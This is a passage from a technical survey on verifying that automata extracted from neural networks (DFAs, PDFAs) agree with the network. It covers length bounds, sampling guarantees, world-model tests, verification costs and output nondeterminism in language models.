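For models that aren't DFAs, the limit on the number of states has to be replaced by another limit. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) defines the length complexity of a class of functions as the smallest length L such that any two different functions in the class differ on some word of length at most L. The paper uses L to determine how long training examples need to be for an idealised learner. Testing every word of length at most L is also enough to prove that a network and its explanation agree exactly, provided that both belong to the class.

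For DFAs with at most c states, Chen and colleagues give a bound of 2c − 2, which is the earlier bound with n and m both equal to c. They also prove that no algorithm can compute a bound for context-free grammars from the size of the grammar, although a finite bound always exists because there are only finitely many grammars of a given size.

A computable bound on the length of the words to check exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two functions are equivalent. Given a bound, the algorithm can compare the two functions on every word up to that length. Given an algorithm for equivalence, one can list all pairs of functions up to a certain size, discard the equivalent pairs and find the shortest word that separates each remaining pair. The length of the longest such word is the bound. The visibly pushdown grammars that da Silva and Yovine extract have a computable bound because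 equivalence between them is decidable. But a verifier can use it only if the network also behaves like a visibly pushdown grammar of known size. Assuming this from the training task is risky, since their transformer accepted thousands of unbalanced strings.

For transformers, much of this work uses C-RASP, a small programming language in which programs count how often certain conditions have held so far in a word. In the simplest class that Chen and colleagues study, a program accepts a binary word of length n if

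a × (number of 1s) − b × n − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, for example, it accepts words with more 1s than 0s. Each program essentially compares the share of 1s with b/a. Two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/T² apart, so among words a few times T² long, some have a share of 1s that falls between them, even allowing for d. Chen and colleagues accordingly prove a bound proportional to T². For a restricted class of two-layer programs, their bound is T raised to a power proportional to the number of conditions in the first layer. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove bounds for transformers directly, including two-layer ones, when the model's internal behaviour on short words can simulate its behaviour on longer ones.

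*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) shows that such results can't extend to all C-RASP programs. Even with two layers, the length needed can grow faster than any computable function of the program's size. The proof uses programs that accept a word only if its symbol counts solve a given system of equations in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a system has a solution, so none can decide in general whether such a program accepts any word. The result carries over to transformers that use more bits of precision inside attention as words get longer.

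Yang and colleagues prove that if precision is fixed everywhere, words of length exponential in the transformer's size are enough to establish exact agreement, and that some cases need a word that long. Real transformers have fixed precision, but the theorem leaves out positional encodings, which tell most transformers where each symbol is in the word.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an explicit bound under similar conditions. Its transformers round the result of every operation to a fixed finite set of numbers, have no positional encodings or layer normalisation, and let each position attend only to earlier ones. If two such transformers agree on all words up to a certain length C, they agree on all words.

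The proof relies on these transformers behaving like DFAs that can never return to a state they have left. A third DFA of this kind can track whether two transformers have disagreed yet. If a word leads this third DFA to a disagreement, deleting every symbol that doesn't change its state gives a word that still produces a disagreement. C therefore only needs to cover the longest possible chain of state changes.

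This structure also limits what such transformers can compute. The smallest DFA for words without 000 moves from Z0 to Z1 on a 0 and back to Z0 on a 1, so no transformer of this type can recognise that language on words of every length.

C is the smaller of two numbers. For two transformers with L layers, width D and d dimensions in each attention head, they are

2r × L × D × F^(d+1) + 1 and the number of ways to choose s items from rL + s,

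where F is how many different numbers the transformer can represent, s is the number of symbols in the alphabet and r is a constant that depends on the number format. With 16-bit numbers and 64 dimensions per head, F^(d+1) is about 2^1040. The other number can be much smaller, but Henry and colleagues prove that any bound on the longest chain must grow at least in proportion to F, which is about 65,000 for 16-bit numbers. Even for two symbols, testing every word up to length 60 would already take more than 10^18 runs.

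A second theorem by Henry and colleagues makes the bound more useful for sampled checks. Suppose two of these transformers disagree on at most a share epsilon of all words up to length K, with every word equally likely. If K is at least

s × (C + ln(1/epsilon) + √(ln²(1/epsilon) + 2C × ln(1/epsilon))),

they disagree on less than 3 × epsilon of all words up to any greater length. The DFA that tracks disagreements leaves each temporary state with probability at least 1/s per symbol, so by length K it has almost certainly reached a state that it can never leave.

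If C were 100, with two symbols and epsilon at 1%, K would be 271. If the network and the explanation agreed on a random sample of 299 words of length up to 271, their disagreement rate would be below 3% for every greater maximum length, with 95% confidence. This would extend a PAC guarantee to words longer than any the verifier had tested, but only if the explanation could be expressed as a transformer of the same type and C were far smaller than these formulas give for ordinary number formats.

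### Reading the weights

A verifier with access to the weights can also examine them instead of running the network. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) studies how many weights an algorithm must read to test whether a network has a given property. Its basic network has binary inputs, one hidden layer with ReLU and a binary output. Deciding whether such a network outputs 0 on every input is NP-hard.

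They relax the question by asking the tester to reject only networks that are far from having the property. A network is far from always outputting 0 if changing up to a share a of the weights in each layer can't make it output 0 on nearly all inputs. The tester picks a few input and hidden nodes at random, reads the weights between them and checks whether this small network, with an adjustment to its output, always outputs 0. With an error probability of at most b, the number of weights it reads is at most proportional to

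ln²(1/(ab)) / a^6.

This number doesn't depend on the size of the network. Czumaj and Sohler also construct networks that this tester rejects, even though random sampling would need exponentially many inputs, on average, to find one on which the output is 1.

In theory, one could use such a test to compare a network with an explanation by combining the two into a single network that outputs 1 whenever they disagree, then testing whether it always outputs 0. Czumaj and Sohler extend their results to several layers, but these networks still have a fixed number of inputs, so the results don't cover a recurrent network that reads words of any length.

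The savings also begin only with very large networks. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the formula gives a minimum of about 28 million weights, before multiplying by an unstated constant. A network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden nodes has about a million weights.

A network that the tester accepts may not always output 0, because the tester is also allowed to accept networks that a limited number of weight changes would fix. This standard is very loose, since Czumaj and Sohler prove that every network of their basic type is close either to always outputting 0 or to outputting 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The result also depends on measuring errors over uniformly random inputs. If the tester must work for any input distribution, the number of queries has to grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

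## How is agreement checked when the network outputs probabilities?

A language model gives a probability to each symbol that could come next and to the word ending there, rather than accepting or rejecting the word. Multiplying these probabilities along a word gives the probability that the model generates it. The usual candidate explanation is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), which changes state like a DFA but stores next-symbol probabilities in each state. The probabilities of a trained network and a PDFA almost never match exactly, so the verifier has to decide which differences count as disagreements.

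### Four definitions of agreement

The verifier can say that two models agree if:

- they rank the same next symbol first after every word
- their probabilities for each next symbol are within some tolerance of each other after every word
- they allow the same next symbols after every word, where a symbol is allowed if its probability exceeds a small threshold
- the total distance between them is small.

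The total distance is the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two models give to a whole word, added up over all words. It is 0 for identical models and 2 for models that never generate the same word.

Suppose the alphabet is {a, b} and, after every word, the network assigns probability 0.46 to a, 0.44 to b and 0.10 to ending the word. The table shows the results of testing four candidates against this network, with a tolerance of 0.1, a threshold of 0.01 and a limit of 0.1 on the total distance.

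| Candidate | Same top symbol | Within tolerance | Same allowed symbols | Small total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a 0.44, b 0.46, end 0.10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (0.09) |
| Matches the network, but after 50 or more symbols gives a 0.80, b 0.10, end 0.10 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (below 0.01) |
| Matches the network, but after exactly 50 symbols gives a 0.51, b 0.49, end 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (0.001) |
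| Always gives a 0.50, b 0.48, end 0.02 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (1.09) |

Each candidate fails only one definition. A large error after 50 symbols barely changes the total distance, because only about one generated word in 200 gets that long, but small errors that recur at every step affect it strongly. The last candidate is never off by more than 0.08, yet its words average 49 symbols, compared with 9 for the network.

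Comparing top symbols, allowed symbols, or probabilities up to a tolerance gives a yes or no for each sampled word, so the sample sizes for accept-or-reject networks still apply. The total distance needs a different test.

Published scores are easy to misread because one name can refer to different measures. "Total variation distance" usually means half the total distance, but some papers use it for the largest gap on any one symbol. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the usual meaning to compare a model's next-symbol probabilities with an equal split among the symbols a DFA allows. It also reports how often the model's top symbol is allowed. If a DFA allows two symbols and the model always gives one of them a probability of 1, the top symbol is always allowed, but the total variation distance from the equal split is 0.5.

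### Extracting an automaton with a tolerance

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) adapted L* to extract PDFAs from recurrent language models. In their version, a membership query returns the probability of a word's last symbol, given the symbols before it. They don't use whole-word probabilities because these are tiny for all long words, so the probabilities of any two long words would be within the tolerance.

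An RNN can produce unlimited different next-symbol distributions, and a PDFA with a separate state for each would be useless as an explanation. Weiss and colleagues therefore let two rows of L*'s table share a state if their corresponding probabilities all differ by at most a tolerance t.

This relation is not transitive. With t = 0.1, a probability of 0.40 is close to 0.48, and 0.48 is close to 0.56, but 0.40 and 0.56 are too far apart. The row with 0.48 could share a state with either of the others, so the same answers from the network can lead to different automata. Merging every row with its neighbours would be worse, since a long enough chain of small steps could put 0.1 and 0.9 in the same state. Weiss and colleagues build the states as follows:

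1. They sort the rows into initial groups by closeness.
2. They split any group in which the same symbol leads different rows to different groups, because a PDFA needs a single next state for each symbol.
3. They split the groups further until all the rows in each group are within t of one another.
4. They repeat step 2, because step 3 can separate rows that other groups relied on being together.

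To answer an equivalence query, Weiss and colleagues generate up to 500 words from the network and the PDFA and compare the two models after every prefix. If they find no counterexample, they accept the PDFA. For a single PDFA, 500 independent words without a counterexample would show with 95% confidence that at most about 0.6% of such words contain one. Angluin's schedule increases the sample for later versions, but Weiss and colleagues do not. Pan (2020), in *Active learning techniques for probabilistic deterministic finite automata extraction from language models*, tried related versions of L*, including one that groups rows greedily, and left a PAC guarantee to future work.

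Weiss and colleagues report two measures. The word error rate is the share of predictions for which the network and the PDFA have different top symbols. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) compares their rankings of the most likely symbols, with more weight on the highest ranks. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives some of their results, along with results for the best n-gram model, which predicts the next symbol from only the last few. SPiCe was a competition in predicting the next symbol of a sequence.

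| Network trained on | States in PDFA | Word error rate | NDCG | Best n-gram's word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cycle of nine states | 9 | 0% | 1.0 | 12.9% |
| SPiCe 1, t = 0.1 | 1 | 37.6% | 0.891 | 33.7% |
| SPiCe 1, t = 0.05 | 152 | 9.3% | 0.971 | 33.7% |
| SPiCe 14, t = 0.1 | 4,999 | 44.2% | 0.716 | 7.9% |

The one-state PDFA for SPiCe 1 passed its equivalence check, although it makes the same prediction after every word and gets the most likely next symbol wrong more than a third of the time. Its NDCG of 0.891 is high only because the measure gives credit for symbols that are likely after most words. Weiss and colleagues got a much better PDFA by halving the tolerance and no longer ignoring rare symbols.

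A tolerance of 0.1 is very loose for SPiCe 1's alphabet of 20 symbols. One model could give a probability of 0.1 to each of ten symbols while another gave 0.1 to each of the other ten. The two models would never produce the same next symbol but would still be within the tolerance.

On six of the ten SPiCe networks, the n-gram had the lowest word error rate of the four methods compared. It failed on languages that require remembering something indefinitely, such as the nine-state cycle, where Weiss and colleagues' method recovered the exact structure.

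### Fixed intervals instead of a tolerance

*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr and Yovine, 2022) avoids the grouping problem by quantizing the probabilities. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treats two distributions as the same if, for every symbol, both probabilities fall in the same interval. This relation is transitive, so each row belongs to exactly one group. With ten intervals, 0.40 and 0.48 fall in the same interval and 0.56 falls in the next. But 0.499 and 0.501 also fall in different intervals, so a tiny difference can create an extra state.

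*Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) generalises this to any transitive definition of "same", such as having the same top symbols or the same allowed symbols. If the definition sorts the model's words into finitely many groups, L* with correct equivalence queries stops and returns an automaton with the fewest possible states. The paper also shows that with k intervals, matching distributions differ by at most 1/k on any symbol.

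Tolerances lack this property, as one of their examples shows. The alphabet has one symbol, and the network stops with probability 0.6 after words of certain lengths and 0.4 after all others. The gaps between those lengths keep growing, so the pattern never repeats. A one-state PDFA that always stops with probability 0.5 is within a tolerance of 0.15 of the network after every word. But 0.4 and 0.6 are not within 0.15 of each other, and grouping the network's words by this tolerance takes infinitely many groups. So a simple explanation can exist even when a learner that merges similar words would never finish finding the states. If the range from 0 to 1 is instead split into three equal intervals, the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 all fall in the middle one, and a single state is enough.

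Mayr, Yovine and others have since applied the approach to large language models. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) studies text generation under an outside constraint, which gives many symbols a probability of exactly zero. Under its definition, two distributions match only if they allow the same symbols, and the learned automaton leaves out transitions that can never occur.

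### Valid next symbols, wrong states

A model can almost always choose a valid next symbol without tracking the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 does not track the board, but its next move is valid in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

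Vafa and colleagues tested transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The true street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and defines a DFA whose states combine the taxi's current intersection with its destination. They counted the transformer as allowing a turn if it gave that turn a probability above 0.01.

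Their compression test checks whether the transformer treats two routes to the same state alike. It generates 30 continuations after one route, and the transformer fails if any of them contains a turn that isn't allowed after the other. The distinction test uses routes to different states and finds continuations that are valid after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the transformer also allows after only that route. Precision is the share of continuations the transformer allows after only one route that are in fact valid after only that route.

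| Training routes | Valid top turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Checking only one turn ahead would have missed the problem, because the random-walk transformer scored 100% for compression on continuations of length one. The errors also affected navigation. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-path transformer's turns with its lowest-ranked valid turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%.

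Two transformers trained on the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. Both did well on one-move tests, but the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. On seating puzzles, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression. The paper's text says that no language model exceeded 40% on this measure, although its table gives one of them 0.53.

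A model can have the right states and still get a low compression score, because the test is very strict. If each of the 30 continuations had 40 turns, and each turn independently had a 1 in 1,700 chance of falling below the threshold, about half of the pairs would fail. To test whether scattered mistakes could explain their results, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk transformer's routes, and the map contained impossible streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate map, which suggests that the transformer's mistakes were not just random.

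### Is the transformer's map wrong?

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same random-walk transformer's activations and reached a different conclusion. They calculated the average activation for each intersection and used these averages to identify the taxi's current position. This method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the intersections. For 99.4% of the intersections, the representation also gave exactly the right set of legal turns.

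They then edited the transformer's activations to move the taxi's represented position to another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the transformer made the correct turn from the new position more than half the time. The transformer therefore uses the represented position when it chooses a turn.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to overlap between these representations, since thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space. On unusual routes, particularly after many turns with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can trigger an illegal turn.

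The compression test often creates such routes. In all 146 pairs inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the transformer's activations put the taxi at the correct shared intersection after both routes. Moving the destination further away lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, but the position remained correct in 99.8% of cases. Such concentrated errors may also explain why Vafa and colleagues' randomly corrupted routes produced a more accurate map.

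Strengthening the correct position signal raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691, removing about a third of the failures. This supports Beckmann and colleagues' explanation, but much of the gap remains. The true street map is still not a faithful explanation of the transformer's outputs, even if the transformer contains a good map. A verifier who used the street map to predict which turns the transformer allows would be wrong on long or unusual routes.

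Training can improve the outputs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains transformers to predict their next internal state as well as the next symbol, and reports a compression score of 0.71 on the random-walk data. Beckmann and colleagues tested this kind of training on smaller transformers and found that it raised the score only from 0.523, with ordinary training, to 0.556.

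Other experiments have looked for automaton states inside transformers. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes a transformer that chose a valid symbol 98.3% of the time, but whose activations did not fully separate the DFA's states. On two other languages, accuracy was 100% and the activations fully separated the states. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies compression and distinction to the sets of active neurons, and concludes that transformers that write out intermediate steps recover the automaton.

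### Testing the whole distribution

Identity testing is the problem of deciding whether an unknown distribution P is close to a known distribution Q, using only samples from P. Here P is the distribution of words that the network generates, and Q comes from the candidate automaton. The test doesn't use the network's probabilities, so it would work on a commercial model that returns only text.

Agarwal and colleagues propose such a test for weighted automata, a class that includes PDFAs. The tester first picks a cut-off length so that Q gives longer words a combined probability below epsilon/3. It then draws samples from P and rejects Q if more than a fraction epsilon/3 of them are longer than the cut-off. Otherwise, it passes the remaining samples to an existing test for distributions over finitely many outcomes.

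If k is the number of words up to the cut-off length, the sample size is proportional to

√k / epsilon² + (k / ln k) × ln(1/delta).

The next table shows the values of this formula for epsilon = 0.1 and delta = 0.05. They omit a constant factor, which the paper does not give.

| Alphabet | Cut-off length | k | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols | 20 | 2,097,151 | About 576,000 |
| 50,000 tokens | 3 | About 1.25 × 10^14 | About 11.5 trillion |

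Unlike an accept-or-reject check, this test needs more words as k grows, because a single generated word gives almost no information about its probability. Suppose Q makes all k words equally likely, while P uses only a random half of them. Their total distance is 1, but a tester who doesn't know which half P uses can detect the difference only from repeated words, and repeats are rare until the sample reaches about √k words. The k/ln k term arises because judging whether a difference is small enough to accept is harder than detecting one.

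### A guarantee without a gap

Agarwal and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 minus delta, their test accepts if the total distance is below epsilon and rejects if it is above. No fixed sample size can guarantee this. Suppose the only words are 0 and 1, Q gives each a probability of 0.5, and epsilon is 0.1. The test must accept if P gives 0 a probability of 0.549 and reject if P gives it 0.551. Telling these apart with a 5% error rate takes roughly 670,000 samples. Telling 0.54999 from 0.55001 takes about 10,000 times as many, but the formula gives the same sample size for both.

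The proof that the test accepts when it should also has a mistake. Words beyond the cut-off contribute at most 2 × epsilon/3 to the total distance, but this doesn't imply the proof's next step, that shorter words contribute less than epsilon/3. If neither distribution produces any word beyond the cut-off and their distance is 0.9 × epsilon, the shorter words contribute all of it. The finite test could then give either answer, because acceptance is guaranteed only below epsilon/3 and rejection only above epsilon. The argument for rejection has a similar problem, because it shows only that shorter words contribute more than epsilon/3, not more than epsilon.

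We can prove a version that leaves a gap between the distances it accepts and those it rejects by counting all words beyond the cut-off as one extra outcome. This never increases the total distance, and reduces it by less than 2 × epsilon/3. A finite test that accepts distances up to epsilon/6 and rejects those above epsilon/3 would then accept every P within epsilon/6 of Q and reject every P more than epsilon away. With epsilon at 0.3, it would accept every P within 0.05 of Q and reject every P more than 0.3 away, with no guarantee for distances in between.

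The printed formula for the cut-off length also appears to be wrong. For a one-state automaton that stops with probability 0.1 after each symbol, with epsilon at 0.1, the formula gives a cut-off of 2, but 73% of the automaton's words are longer than that. The correct cut-off is 32. With a two-symbol alphabet, k is then about 8.6 billion, and the sample size formula gives more than a billion samples.

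Agarwal and colleagues have not run their method on real transformers, which they attribute to the amount of computation required. A verifier who can read the network's probabilities can avoid most of that computation. For each word w the network generates, the verifier records 1 − Q(w)/P(w), or zero if Q(w) is larger than P(w). The average of these numbers estimates half the total distance. Each number is between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 words are enough to estimate the total distance to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, whatever the value of k.

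## What does a sampled check cost, and what if the network's answers vary?

Nearly all the cost of a sampled check comes from running the network, because a DFA reads a word almost instantly. If each symbol costs the same, a whole extraction costs

(n × l + q × m) × c,

where n is the number of sampled words in all the checks, l is their mean length, q is the number of membership queries, m is their mean length and c is the cost per symbol.

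Making epsilon ten times smaller multiplies n by ten, while making delta ten times smaller adds only about 2.3/epsilon words to each check.

The number of membership queries depends mostly on the automaton. For a DFA with s states over k symbols, L* fills at most

s × (k + 1) × (s + t × (s − 1))

table entries, where t is the length of the longest counterexample. With ten states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 20 symbols, this is 5,700 queries.

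The choice of learner affects the number of checks. For some TAYSIR networks, Muškardin and colleagues used the KV algorithm, which needs one learning round for every state of the DFA, while L* usually needs fewer. They capped one extraction at 1,500 rounds. They did not use Angluin's schedule, under which the 1,500th check alone would require about 209,000 words with epsilon and delta at 0.005.

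### Two budgets

Suppose a verifier extracts a ten-state DFA over two symbols, with epsilon and delta at 0.005. Ten full checks run the network on about 18,200 words, and 5,700 membership queries bring the total to about 24,000 runs. This is a cautious estimate, since most checks that fail will stop early.

Checking a small recurrent network costs very little. At Khmelnitsky and colleagues' average of 3,100 words a second, 24,000 runs take about eight seconds. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for computing time beyond a free allowance, with a five-minute minimum, according to its *Pricing* page. On a machine of that speed, the job would therefore cost less than half a cent. The same machine could do about 11 million runs in an hour. If a fixed explanation agreed with the network on all of them, its disagreement rate would be below about 1 in 3.7 million, with 95% confidence.

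A large language model costs more because every call includes instructions as well as the word. The table gives the cost of 24,000 calls, assuming that each uses 300 input tokens and either 10 output tokens for an answer alone or 1,000 for reasoning followed by an answer. It uses the prices that Anthropic listed in November 2026 and OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed in September.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Short answers | With reasoning |
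|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.84 | $13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $1.73 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $34 | $509 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $84 | $1,272 |

The length of the words hardly affects the cost, because the instructions and the reasoning use most of the tokens. Budgets like these also go out of date quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut Luna's price by roughly 80% in July, so the same job would have cost about five times as much before then.

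The next table shows what happens to the Opus 5.5 budget, with reasoning, when the verifier changes epsilon or delta.

| Epsilon | Delta | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 24,000 | $509 |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 188,000 | $3,986 |
| 0.005 | 0.0005 | 28,500 | $604 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 7,100 | $151 |

### Loosening the guarantee to save money

Da Silva and Yovine set epsilon and delta to 0.005 for their artificial targets but to 0.05 for a transformer, because each run of the transformer took more computation. The change cut the first check from 1,199 words to 74. The larger epsilon alone would have cut it to 120. An explanation that is wrong on 1% of words passes the 74-word check about 48% of the time, and the 1,199-word check about once in 170,000 tries.

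They also compared the two extracted grammars on 200 random trees instead of 2,000, which raises the rule of three's upper bound on the disagreement rate to 1.5%, even if the grammars agreed on every tree.

A looser check doesn't reduce the learner's membership queries by the same factor. Those queries account for about 80% of the calls in the last row of the table.

### Which savings preserve the guarantee

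Batching, or running many words through the network at once, preserves the guarantee if each word's output doesn't depend on the other words in its batch, which is not always true of language models. A verifier that stops at the first disagreement wastes at most one batch of work. Anthropic and OpenAI also charge half price for requests that can wait, and a sampled check can use this discount because the verifier can draw all its words in advance.

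Caching means storing outputs and reusing them when a word comes up again. With a binary alphabet and a stopping probability of 0.1, a sample of 1,199 words contains about 650 different ones. Caching saves about 45% of the runs but only about 12% of the symbols, because the repeated words are short. Caching is more useful with a paid interface, where short words cost almost as much as long ones. The guarantee still holds if the network's answers don't vary and the verifier counts every repeated word, as before.

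Reusing one sample for every check usually breaks the guarantee. Muškardin and colleagues stored the network's outputs for a known validation set and used those words as extra tests. A verifier can safely add such tests as long as each check also uses its full number of new random words.

Testing short words first also preserves the guarantee if the verifier draws the whole sample beforehand and passes the explanation only after testing every word in it. The first disagreement is the shortest counterexample in the sample, which Bounded-L* needs. But if the money runs out halfway, the words tested so far are not a random sample, and agreement on them gives no bound for longer words.

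### Why the same input can give different outputs

So far we have assumed that the network always gives the same answer to the same word. Language models usually choose each token at random from their predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely token, but its output can still vary.

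Rounding is one cause of varying answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The software chooses the order based partly on the batch size, so other people's requests can slightly change a model's scores. If the top two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one ranks first. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) also lists changes in routing and model version as causes. A fixed random seed makes the random choices repeatable, but it usually can't control these other causes on a hosted service.

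*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small language model's top token when the model processed a sequence alone and in a batch of 32. With 16-bit numbers, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were closest. Running the sequences alone a second time changed nothing, and a separate test with 32-bit numbers found no changes from batching. *MarginGate* (2026) reports changes at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five models.

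These rates depend heavily on the set-up. For another version of the small model, batching changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps in 256-token sequences and at none in 512-token sequences. Small changes also have more chances to alter a long answer. In a test with answers averaging 119 tokens, 53.8% of a fine-tuned model's answers differed in at least one place when the inputs were run in a batch instead of alone.

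To check a yes-or-no explanation, a verifier needs to know only whether the final answer changes. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 identical requests to 14 commercial services, five times on each of two days. Each request asked whether documents met a requirement and allowed three possible labels. Twelve services changed at least one label. Within a day, the chance that two runs gave different labels ranged from zero to 13.7%. Two services, both running Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same labels all day but changed one or two the next day.

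Eight of the services rejected temperature zero and four ignored it. Both services that offered Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it for that model. The chance of different labels was 3.4% through Anthropic's interface, but no label changed within a day through Amazon's. These requests contained whole documents, so answers to a question about a short word might vary less.

Turning off reasoning to save money can make the answers vary more. When Suzuki turned off reasoning for GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's interface, the number of requests whose labels varied rose from 14 to 42 out of 70.

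### Testing a network whose answers vary

If each run flips the network's usual answer with probability f, independently of the others, a perfectly correct explanation agrees on all n words with probability (1 − f)^n. A verifier with epsilon at 0.1% and delta at 0.05 needs 2,995 words without a disagreement. If f is also 0.1%, a perfectly correct explanation passes only about 5% of the time.

One remedy is to allow some disagreements. If the explanation's true disagreement rate is p, the rate the verifier observes is, on average,

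d = p + f − 2pf.

To reject explanations with p above epsilon, the verifier sets p to epsilon in this formula, then chooses a sample size n and a number of allowed disagreements a so that

Σ C(n, j) × d^j × (1 − d)^(n − j) ≤ delta,

with j running from 0 to a. This works well if epsilon is much larger than f. With epsilon at 1%, the earlier test of 773 words with three disagreements allowed passes a correct explanation about 99% of the time when f is 0.1%. If epsilon and f are both 0.1%, the verifier has to distinguish an observed rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. Keeping both kinds of error near 5% takes about 15,700 words, with up to 22 disagreements allowed.

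The verifier can estimate f by running the network twice on each word in a set, since the two answers differ with probability 2f(1 − f). Overestimating f makes the test too lenient, so the verifier should use the lowest plausible value.

The other remedy is to run each word several times and take the majority answer. With r runs, where r is odd, the majority is wrong with probability

Σ C(r, j) × f^j × (1 − f)^(r − j),

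with j running from (r + 1)/2 to r. For three runs this is 3f² − 2f³, or about 3 in a million when f is 0.1%. A correct explanation then fails the 2,995-word test less than 1% of the time.

Instead of running every word three times, the verifier can run each word once and run it twice more only if the first answer disagrees with the explanation. This misses a real counterexample about one time in a thousand, when the network's first answer happens to flip. Testing 2,998 words instead of 2,995 makes up for that, and checking a correct explanation takes only about six extra runs on average.

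Majority voting helps much less if the variation comes from a few words on which the network is almost undecided. In Suzuki's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's interface, all the variation within a day came from four of the 70 requests. On those four, about six in ten pairs of runs gave different labels, which is what a three-to-two split among five runs would produce. Suppose the network labels 0.2% of words at random, with even odds, and never varies on the rest. The average flip rate is then 0.1%, but the majority label on those words is also random, so a correct explanation still fails the 2,995-word test about 95% of the time. The verifier should list such words separately as undecided.

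Repeated runs may also not be independent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty point out that the same batch shape gives the same result every time, so three identical runs can all give the same flipped answer. The verifier should vary the batch between repetitions.

If the verifier runs the model on its own machines, it may be able to remove the variation altogether. Suzuki served an open-weight model with software that makes its output independent of the batch. All 350 outputs were identical to those from sending one request at a time, even with eight senders working at once. Without this software, labels changed on 5 of 70 requests. The software made the run 18% slower. Switching to a different GPU model still changed 30 of 650 labels on identical prompts.

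### How false counterexamples affect L*

L* assumes that every answer is correct and permanent. If the network's answer for a word changes during a check, L* treats that word as a counterexample and changes the DFA to fit the new answer.

Suppose a network accepts exactly the words without 000, and L* has already found the correct four-state DFA. During the next check, the network rejects 1111 by mistake. If L* stores this answer, it needs a DFA that rejects 1111 but otherwise behaves as before, and the smallest one has nine states. The five new states track whether the word so far is empty, 1, 11, 111 or 1111, and they are needed only because of a single random error. A reader might conclude that the network treats 1111 specially.

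Membership queries can cause the same problem. With f at 0.1%, 5,700 queries produce about six wrong answers on average. A wrong answer can make two equivalent states look different. L* then makes more queries about the extra state, some of which may also get wrong answers, so the extraction may never finish. Running each query three times independently and taking the majority answer reduces the expected number of wrong answers to about 0.02. The verifier should also rerun every counterexample before giving it to L*.

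### What to report

Readers can judge a sampled check only if they know how the verifier carried it out.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Sampling distribution | The procedure for drawing words, with its alphabet, length limits and probabilities |
| Sample size | The number of words on which the verifier compared both outputs, along with epsilon and delta |
| Disagreements | Their number, the words themselves, and any words whose answers varied |
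| Stopping rule | The number of disagreements allowed, when the verifier could stop, and whether a time or money limit ended the run |
| Revisions | The number of earlier versions that failed, how delta was divided, and whether each check used new words |
| Software settings | The model version, service, date, temperature, seed, reasoning setting, number format, batch size and GPU model, and how many times each word was run |

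Da Silva and Yovine report their random seeds, epsilon, delta, tree depth and sample sizes, which is more than many papers do. Their tables give the number of membership queries, but not the number of checks per extraction or how many of the sampled trees were well-formed.

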